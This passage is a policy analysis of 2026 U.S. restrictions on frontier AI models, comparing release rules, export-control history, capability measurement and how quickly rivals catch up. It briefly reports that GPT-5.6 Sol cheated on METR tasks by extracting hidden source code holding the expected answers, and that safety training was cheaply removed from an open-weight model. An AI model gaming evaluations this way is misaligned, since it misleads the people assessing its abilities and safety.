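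More is known about the NSA's intervention in encryption research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind some widely used ciphers. The companies had not broken the ciphers but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the work.

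VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprint of a Reuters story, all three had. Anthropic had held off since October, and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they were restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in common ciphers.

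The NSA is considering stricter rules under which people in the AI industry might need a security clearance to do sensitive work on ciphers, and the agency might get the first look at any important discovery. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had objected to the delay of GPT-5.6, but he supported the government on encryption, calling it a special case in which officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

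These rules would create a narrower secret tier. The public could still buy the strongest models, but only cleared people could use them for one particular job. This would affect far fewer customers than banning a whole model, but it would depend on safeguards to stop everyone else from using the models for that job, and a gap in safeguards led Commerce to act against Fable 5.

### What was classified

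Press coverage of "secret" models and "secret" rules tends to run several things together. As of early December, the position was:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Not classified; their makers own them and announced them publicly |
| The tests of cyber capability | Classified under the executive order |
| The threshold for a covered frontier model | Set through the same classified process and unpublished |
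| The voluntary framework | Shown to participating companies; withheld from the public, partly as classified |
| The full list of trusted partners | Unpublished |
| The letter of 12 June | Confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June |

The government kept its own judgements secret and left the models in private hands. This avoided the legal difficulty of classifying something a company had built with its own money. It also meant that Anthropic's American staff could still work with models that ordinary customers could not use, though the directive barred the company's foreign employees from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18.

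### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation with a few temporary security measures. The disclaimer in the executive order supports this, and so does how quickly officials backed down. InfoQ (2026) reported that while Fable 5 was still offline, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and the model to go "back into general release" as soon as possible. This urgency suggests that the administration did not want a lasting gap between the two tiers.

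*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Its best evidence is that, two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI accepted a request it plainly disliked and then waited for permission to launch. The article also accuses the administration of contradicting its own disclaimer.

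The disclaimer did not strictly contradict Commerce's action against Anthropic, because it limits only what the order itself authorises, and Commerce acted under export law. But this makes the disclaimer much less reassuring, since officials can promise not to require licences under one law and then require them under another. Lutnick explicitly demanded a licence in his letter to Anthropic, so that requirement was formal rather than de facto. For OpenAI, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of those 12 days. Whether the term still applies depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part in the framework, and no such case is publicly known.

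The think tank worries more about favouritism. It suggests that an administration could use secret rules to make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or to approve one company's model and delay its competitor's. It offers no evidence that officials have done this. It also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow this for limited periods, with public disclosure and court review. Similarly, even on the day it lost both models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

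The America First Policy Institute supports the June restrictions but complains that they missed the most capable models. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, and no export control applied to it. If so, a foreign employee whom the letter barred from using Mythos 5 could have used a more capable model. The executive order has a similar gap because the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers would not have to provide them.

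The institute is most concerned about theft. If China stole a model that American officials had never seen, it could attack with abilities that nobody in the government had prepared for. The NSA's reported scrutiny of unreleased models may have left the government somewhat better prepared since the institute wrote. But the agency can examine only the models it knows about, and no published rule requires a company to tell the agency about a model it does not intend to sell.

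## Rules for deciding what the public version may do

In June 2026 American officials held models back without publishing a rule for when the public could have them. That month Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it. He expected it to refuse every request for a general release until it knew. He was too pessimistic, since officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. But a permanent tiered regime would need a rule, at least so that companies knew what they could build for sale.

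There are four main candidates:

| Rule | What officials measure | Who decides | When a model goes on sale | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public ceiling | The model's score on a chosen test | Whoever sets and runs the test | At once if it scores below the ceiling, otherwise never | Foreign models pass the ceiling |
| Fixed release delay | The time since the model was finished | Lawmakers, once | When the delay ends | A rival catches up sooner |
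| Rising ceiling | The model and the best one available elsewhere | An agency that keeps track of foreign models | When someone else offers an equal | The agency misjudges what others offer |
| Removal of selected abilities | What the public version can still do in the chosen fields | Testers who try to bring the abilities back | When it passes their tests | Users recover the abilities |

A delay requires the least judgement, but the other rules need someone who can test models well and quickly. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three candidates for this role. Developers are fast, but nobody checks their conclusions. Regulators have legal authority, but their thresholds are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third candidate, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute.

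The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants its budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. His alternative is private auditors licensed by the government, who might be harder for a White House to pressure. But the AI companies would be paying the auditors, who would also find it harder to get classified information. Their limited access would be a serious problem in a tiered regime, because much of what they needed to know would be secret.

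### One model line under four rules

Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every six months, and each scores twice as high as the last on some test. Foreign developers match each model after twelve months. The government is choosing between a ceiling of 200 points, a six-month delay, a ceiling equal to the best foreign model's score, and the removal of hacking abilities. The last four columns show the best model the developer could sell to the public under each rule:

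| Month | Secret model | Best foreign model | Ceiling of 200 | Six-month delay | Rising ceiling | Hacking removed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 12 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 18 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 400 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 800 | 200 | 1,600 | 800 | 3,200 |
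| 36 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 200 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

*Score on everything except hacking.

The fixed ceiling has no effect until month 12, when the secret model is twice as good as the public one. By month 18 the secret model is four times as good, and foreign developers reach the ceiling. By month 24 they sell a model twice as good as the American public model. From month 18 on, the secret model stays four times as good as the best model anyone in the world can buy. Its advantage over the American public model keeps growing and reaches 32 times by month 36, but this growth withholds nothing more from foreign rivals. By then American developers are selling a model one-eighth as good as their competitors'.

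Under the delay, the public model is always half as good as the secret one. In general, for this model line:

*secret score ÷ public score = 2^(delay in months ÷ 6)*

A delay only postpones the public's access to an ability. The 400-point model exists in month 12 and goes on sale in month 18. If 400 points is enough for an amateur to break into a power company, the delay gives power companies six months to prepare. A twelve-month delay would give them twelve months. An eighteen-month delay would still give them only twelve, because the attacker could use a foreign model by then, and it would leave American customers with a model half as good as the foreign one.

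The rising ceiling keeps the gap at four times as long as foreign competitors stay twelve months behind, but real competitors may be closer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If scores double every six months, that lag would make the gap only 1.6 to 2.2 times. The agency also has to keep its figures up to date. If it checked the foreign market only in months 0, 12, 24 and 36, the American product would be half as good as the foreign one for the second half of every year.

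Removing hacking abilities does the least harm to ordinary customers, who get the newest model for everything else. But it gives the government no advantage in other fields, and it is the riskiest rule if the safeguards fail. Someone who got past them in month 24 would have the hacking ability of a 1,600-point model, while the public version under the delay would give them at most that of an 800-point model.

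A government could combine rules, for example by releasing a model after six months or when an equally capable foreign model appears, whichever comes first. The American satellite licences of 2020 work roughly this way, since their temporary conditions expire but can end early if foreign companies offer the same data. For AI, this seems better than any of the four rules alone. It would avoid the worst result of a fixed delay, in which customers wait for something that foreign companies already sell. If the agency were slow to notice a foreign model, the delay would still end after six months.

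### The test for supercomputer exports

The United States had similar difficulties in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of powerful computers that could help design weapons or break codes. In 1984 it had agreed with Japan to control about ten machines by name. The terms were unpublished, and manufacturers came to think the licensing decisions were arbitrary. AI companies could make the same complaint about the classified threshold of 2026. In 1991 the two governments switched to a numerical threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

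Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, worked out how to choose such a number. They started from three conditions. Important military or intelligence work must require powerful computers, hostile countries must be capable of doing that work, and governments must be able to control who gets the machines. If any of these is false, the restriction is pointless or impossible to enforce. The first and third conditions give limits for the threshold:

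*level that nobody can control < workable threshold < level that important military uses require*

The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries already had or that was too hard to track. A computer was hard to track if it was small, sold in large numbers and available from many resellers. For the upper bound, Goodman and his co-authors asked engineers and military users for the least powerful computer that would do each job. They then looked for the least demanding jobs that still needed a computer above the lower bound.

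In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have worked. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By their figures, the first group of uses would be beyond control within about two years and the second by 2000. New uses might appear that needed faster machines, but existing uses would need less computing as software improved, so the range was shrinking from both ends.

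Goodman and colleagues also allowed for commercial interests. If many customers wanted computers just above the lower bound and few weapons projects needed them, the government might reasonably set the threshold higher and give up control of those few projects. It should avoid setting the threshold just above the computers that many military projects needed, because that would release them. An AI regulator could similarly allow an improvement that was valuable to businesses but made little difference to an army.

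### How often the threshold rose

President Clinton's new export policy of October 1995 drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), according to Georgia Tech's page on the study. The thresholds below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Those from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers had a lower limit until 2000.

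| Date | Threshold in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the threshold seven times, to almost a thousand times its original level, so on average it doubled about once a year. The study had recommended a review at least every twelve months, but officials left the civilian threshold at 7,000 Mtops for three and a half years and then raised it five times in the next two and a half. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer could do 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, which means many office workers had a machine that the 1996 rule would have kept from China.

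Officials also misjudged what was available, in both directions. In 2000 they set the threshold at 28,000 Mtops. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), pointed out that people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000. The 1995 study had warned that the controls could collapse if manufacturers moved to simple building blocks that customers could combine. But clusters were harder to operate than single machines, and a Pentagon analysis in 2001 concluded that the two were not equivalent.

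The increase to 190,000 Mtops came too early. The administration justified it by predicting that computers of about that speed would be widely available in early 2002, and listed ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was doing so by May. The limit rose too soon because the Commerce Department relied mostly on what it heard from the industry, which wanted the increase. A limit that is meant to rise can also stay too low if officials neglect it, as the limit on images of Israel did.

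A more basic disagreement was over what "available" means. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* disputed that countries such as China could freely buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competition there. But the 1995 study had also counted as available any computers that were too numerous to track, whoever made them. The study's definition suits AI better, because once an American company publishes a model's weights, the model is beyond control even if no foreign developer can match it. American open-weight developers could therefore raise the lower bound themselves.

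A follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable in 1998 but "much weaker than in the past". Few military uses still clearly met all three conditions. After Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, American officials negotiated for two years and got them moved to a civilian centre. Enforcement would be harder for model weights, because a thief can copy them.

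### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed AI models, whose developers do not publish their weights. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, put this threshold at roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Officials would normally refuse a licence for most other companies.

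BIS (2025) restricted where developers could send a model's weights but did not limit how capable a public model could be. It did not prohibit developers from giving customers access over the internet, and it exempted anyone who intentionally published a model's weights. An American company could therefore need a licence to put its weights in a data centre in India but not to publish them online. Officials had judged that, for now, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks.

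Under the supercomputer test, the best open-weight model sets at least part of the lower bound, since nobody can control who has it. The 2025 rule therefore included a second exemption, for closed models trained with fewer operations than anyone would need to match the best open-weight model. Suppose that matching it took at least 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be over the basic threshold, but it could not be as good as the open one, so restricting it would achieve nothing. The exemption's limit would rise automatically as open-weight models improved.

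The exemption would have been hard to apply, though. To know the fewest operations needed to match a model, officials would have to know the most efficient way to train it, and companies keep their best methods secret. That number would also fall as methods improved, so a closed model could lose its exemption even if neither it nor the open-weight model had changed.

Another clause covered companies that trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private. They needed a licence to export the new weights if the extra training came to more than 25% of the total or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. If the open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 10^26 more, for a total of 4 × 10^26, without needing a licence.

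The rule had no real upper bound, because BIS did not derive the figure of 10^26 from the abilities needed for the dangers it named, such as cyberattacks and help for amateurs building weapons. The executive order of June 2026 based its threshold on hacking ability, but with no apparent check on whether foreign models already have that ability. A regulator would need to know both the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous and the level foreign models have already reached to tell whether any workable threshold exists.

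The rule was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The announcement only began the process, according to a GAO decision, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that it was still there and that officials were not enforcing it.

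### Why capability is hard to measure

Officials never found a lasting measure even for computers. Export controls used a speed measure called Mtops, but by 2000 government and industry experts considered it invalid because it did not reflect new processor designs or clusters. The countries that coordinate these controls adopted a different formula in 2005. AI models are even harder to measure, because people want to control what a model can do rather than how fast it runs.

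Training operations are easy to count, and developers can estimate the number before they start. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. But training methods keep improving, so a given ability takes fewer operations each year. If the number halved every year, an ability that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 8 × 10^25 in 2026, putting it under the American threshold even though it would be just as dangerous. Hyperdimensional describes this as a serious obstacle to any threshold based on a model's characteristics, and predicts that Mythos-level ability will become much cheaper within 6 to 18 months. Toh and Jain would still use training operations as a first screen, but rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities.

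Those tests tend to understate what a model can do. They show what it did for a particular group of testers, and someone more persistent may get more out of it. Suppose a model finds a working attack in only 5% of its attempts. An attacker who can cheaply check the results can let it try again and again:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^(number of attempts)*

If a model completes a harmful task in about 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%, assuming that each attempt is independent. A tester who allowed five attempts would see a success only 23% of the time and might judge the model harmless.

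Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same low score as one that can't. To enforce a ceiling, officials would have to test the model without its safeguards, so the developer would have to give them a version it would never sell. When the rule is to remove selected abilities, officials have to try to get past the safeguards, and they can never be sure they have tried everything. Before Fable 5's launch, testers missed the gap in its safeguards that Amazon's researchers found. Sexton says that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

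A test can also be too easy. The flaw described in Amazon's report would not help set a ceiling, because even small, older models could show how to exploit it.

A model can also become more dangerous after officials have approved it. Customers can connect it to software tools, let it work for days without supervision or have many copies share a task. Toh and Jain would therefore rate autonomy separately, on a scale from a model that only answers questions to one that can acquire resources or start copies of itself. They would then apply the strictest category that any of their measures indicates. This seems right for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can control how customers use it. It doesn't help much with an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can add the tools.

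Further training can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The amount of training involved was far below the 25% limit in the 2025 rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making open-weight release depend on how safe a model has proved to be. In a tiered regime, this would probably mean a lower ceiling for models that people can download than for those they use over the internet, which a developer can still withdraw.

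All four rules assume a finished model that can be tested or given a date. In Hyperdimensional, Ball expects that some future models may learn continually, so their weights would change daily or differ between customers. An official would then not know when a six-month delay began, and a test result might be out of date within a week. Ball proposes regulating the company rather than each model, with outside auditors checking whether it follows its own safety plan. That might make developers more careful, but in a tiered regime someone would still have to decide how much the public version may learn before it must be retested.

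## How quickly other developers match a secret model

Unless the model is stolen, the exclusive lead lasts until the model is released or the strongest developer not bound by the rule matches it, whichever comes first. OpenAI is an outside developer if the rule applies only to Anthropic, but if it applies to every American company, the strongest outside developer is probably Chinese. In 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic on some tests within weeks, while Chinese companies usually took four to eight months to match American models. A one-year release delay would therefore give the American government an exclusive lead of perhaps eight months at best.

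### From months to capability

An outsider that is six months behind has today what the secret tier had six months ago. How much worse off it is depends on how often the secret tier has doubled its capability since then:

*capability gap = 2^(exclusive lead ÷ doubling time)*

The most widely used doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. As of October 2026, METR estimated a faster doubling time of 129 days (4.2 months) for models released after 2023, with a likely range of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

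| Exclusive lead | Gap if the doubling time is 4 months | Gap at METR's 129 days | Gap across METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.7 times | 2.2 to 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 7.1 times | 5.0 to 11.4 times |

If the best public model can handle tasks that take an expert eight hours, a secret model six months ahead can handle tasks of about 21 hours. That lead is very useful to an agency whose important jobs take two or three working days, but much less useful if those jobs take a month.

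METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier work, and their time horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter. Time horizons also don't reflect how much a model costs to run or how many copies its owner can afford, which might matter more to an intelligence agency than a somewhat longer horizon.

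METR's time-horizon measure is also becoming unreliable for the models that a government would most likely want to keep secret. METR warns against trusting its figures above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. At the current doubling time, that difference equals more than 19 months of progress. The gaps in the table are therefore rough guides at best.

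### Undisclosed models and public ones

The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of those available to the public in early 2026, but it does not explain how it arrived at the number. The known cases suggest the estimate is reasonable but perhaps low. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and released a public version 63 days later, and OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it. Both companies must have finished training before the announcements, so the real gaps were longer.

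A lead of two months is hard to detect with existing tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months of progress is worth about 2.3 points, which is less than the margin of error for GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 with a range of 155.4 to 165.8.

Developers also keep improving a model after outsiders have seen it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April and then received a newer version that was markedly better at hacking. Within about a month, the first results were out of date as a measure of Anthropic's position.

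These two months measure a company's lead over its customers, not over its competitors, which have undisclosed models too. But they could add to the American lead over China, which researchers usually measure by comparing release dates. If an American company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equal model six months after that release, the American model goes unmatched for up to eight months. The true figure is lower if the Chinese company also held its model before releasing it.

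### One American company and another

American companies overtake each other quickly. The scores and release dates published by Epoch AI give these intervals for some of the leading models:

| Model | Score | A competitor's model that passed it | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 15 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 3 weeks |
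| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 weeks |

Most of these differences are smaller than the margin of error, so the exact order means little. But the companies are plainly close together, and not only the three that usually lead. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, about what Anthropic had reached two months earlier. A government that restricted only one company would gain a few weeks, or at best a few months. To gain more time, it would have to restrict all of them at once, including any that had not yet released a model.

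### Chinese and open-weight models

Since 2023 every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has evaluated two of them. It published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

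| Models | Date of the estimate | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | General index | 7 on average |
| Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | American government, five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | American government, four fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | American government, hacking | 4 |
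| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | British government, hacking | 4 to 7 |

Some of the disagreement is about which tests to use. On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included private ones, which a developer cannot train for. On one private test, which involves rewriting software tools in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a well-known public programming test, the same three models scored 74%, 79% and 81%.

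CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. Each 400-point lead on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

CAISI found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch's data support this lag, which matters because CAISI, as an American agency, might be suspected of preferring tests that Chinese models do badly on. On Epoch's index, the first Chinese models to match GPT-5 were GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which also came out in April 2026. Epoch's average lag of four months may be too short, because it corresponds to a gap of eight points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain that much.

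News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence found that it shrank from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University figure of 2.7% in April, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

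Different estimates of the gap between models could all be right, because the difference in scores shrinks as both models approach 100%. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a school mathematics competition and Mythos scored 99.5%. On a test of writing attacks on the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos scored 57%. An average over many easy tests would make the two models look nearly equal, even though only Mythos would be worth keeping secret.

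A developer planning to keep a model secret can reasonably assume that others will match it in four to eight months. At METR's doubling time, a lead of that length is a capability gap of about two to four times.

### How long Mythos stayed ahead

Mythos is the best available test of these estimates, because Anthropic announced it on a known date, restricted its use, and let two governments measure its abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

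OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement. It also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but by then the newer version of Mythos was managing 6 of 10. That version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had done before. In CAISI's tests GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos at hacking puzzles and worse at writing browser attacks:

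| Model | Days after Mythos | Network attacks finished | Hacking puzzles | Browser attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 0 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 3 of 10 | 71% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 70 | None | 39% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 100 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 32% |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was about two weeks on the puzzles and longer on browser attacks. By 23 July, some publicly released American models had completed the network attack in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead on that test had disappeared within three and a half months, even counting the improved version of Mythos.

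OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos in sixteen days. GPT-5.5 must already have been far along in development, and would presumably have come out at about the same time if Anthropic had kept Mythos completely secret.

Open-weight models had not caught up by July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model completed 17 steps of the network attack on average, fewer than the first version of Mythos. In the browser test, it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

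An attacker may not need a model that good. If Kimi K3 finishes the network attack once in ten attempts, someone who can run it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are cheap with some open-weight models. AISI put the price of one full attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and failed attempts on a real network would probably attract attention.

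If open-weight models trailed Mythos by the usual four to seven months, one would have matched it between early August and early November. AISI cautioned against assuming this, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances and the usual lag was measured using older models.

### Cheaper training and the shortage of chips

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two simultaneous effects of the falling cost of training on competition. Under the access effect, more developers can afford a given ability as its price falls. Under the performance effect, every developer gets a better model for the same money, so those with the most computing power tend to reach new abilities first.

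Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train this year and the price halves every year. A company with $125 million can afford it in three years. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would cost $8 billion today, so it is still three years ahead. A government can therefore expect other developers to match any given ability, while the secret models stay ahead as long as their developer keeps outspending everyone else.

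If spending were all that mattered, its effect on the lag would be easy to calculate:

*lag = time for training costs to halve × log₂(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing)*

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If the computation needed to reach a given score halves every year, Moonshot should have needed three and a half years to catch up. For more efficient training alone to explain the shorter gap, the computation needed would have had to halve every seven weeks.

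Moonshot evidently had other help. Followers can read published research and don't need to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Distillation may also help, but how much is disputed. Leaders also don't always use computing power efficiently. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations on Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

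The claim that scarce chips hold China back is therefore only partly right. The shortage is real, and it may well be the reason no Chinese model has led the index. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American companies, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, with Chinese ones, which economise and may give up some performance. But a tenfold disadvantage in training has set Chinese companies back by months rather than years, and it hasn't kept their models small. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, previously the largest open-weight model, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On its first day, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

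It is unclear whether the gap narrowed or widened over 2026. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking through most of 2025 and only 4 to 7 months behind by July. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a similar figure for open-weight Chinese models generally, from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. But Ahmed warned in November that the gap was widening, and blamed export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

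The time it takes to match a secret model probably understates how much chips matter after training. A country with few chips might match the model in six months but be able to run only a tenth as many copies. For work that many copies can share, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, the country with more chips would keep an advantage long after its model had been matched.

### Whether a secret tier could pull away

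These lags all date from a period when people did most AI research. Some researchers expect that to change. They argue that a developer with the best model would use it to build the next one faster, then use that one to speed up the work again, until other developers could not keep up. A developer with a secret model would then need only a small initial lead to stay ahead.

This feedback would not necessarily make the lag longer. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and follows exactly the same path. When it gets a model that doubles the speed of research, its own research speeds up too, just as the leader's did six months earlier. It stays six months behind. The capability gap grows anyway, because each month contains more progress:

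| Doubling time | Gap with a lead of six months |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The lag itself will grow only if the leader has something the follower won't get later, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A shortage of chips has set China back only months so far, but it could set China back much further if most researchers were AI models, because a country could no longer make up for the shortage with more or better people.

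Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR says the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress in hacking has clearly accelerated. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

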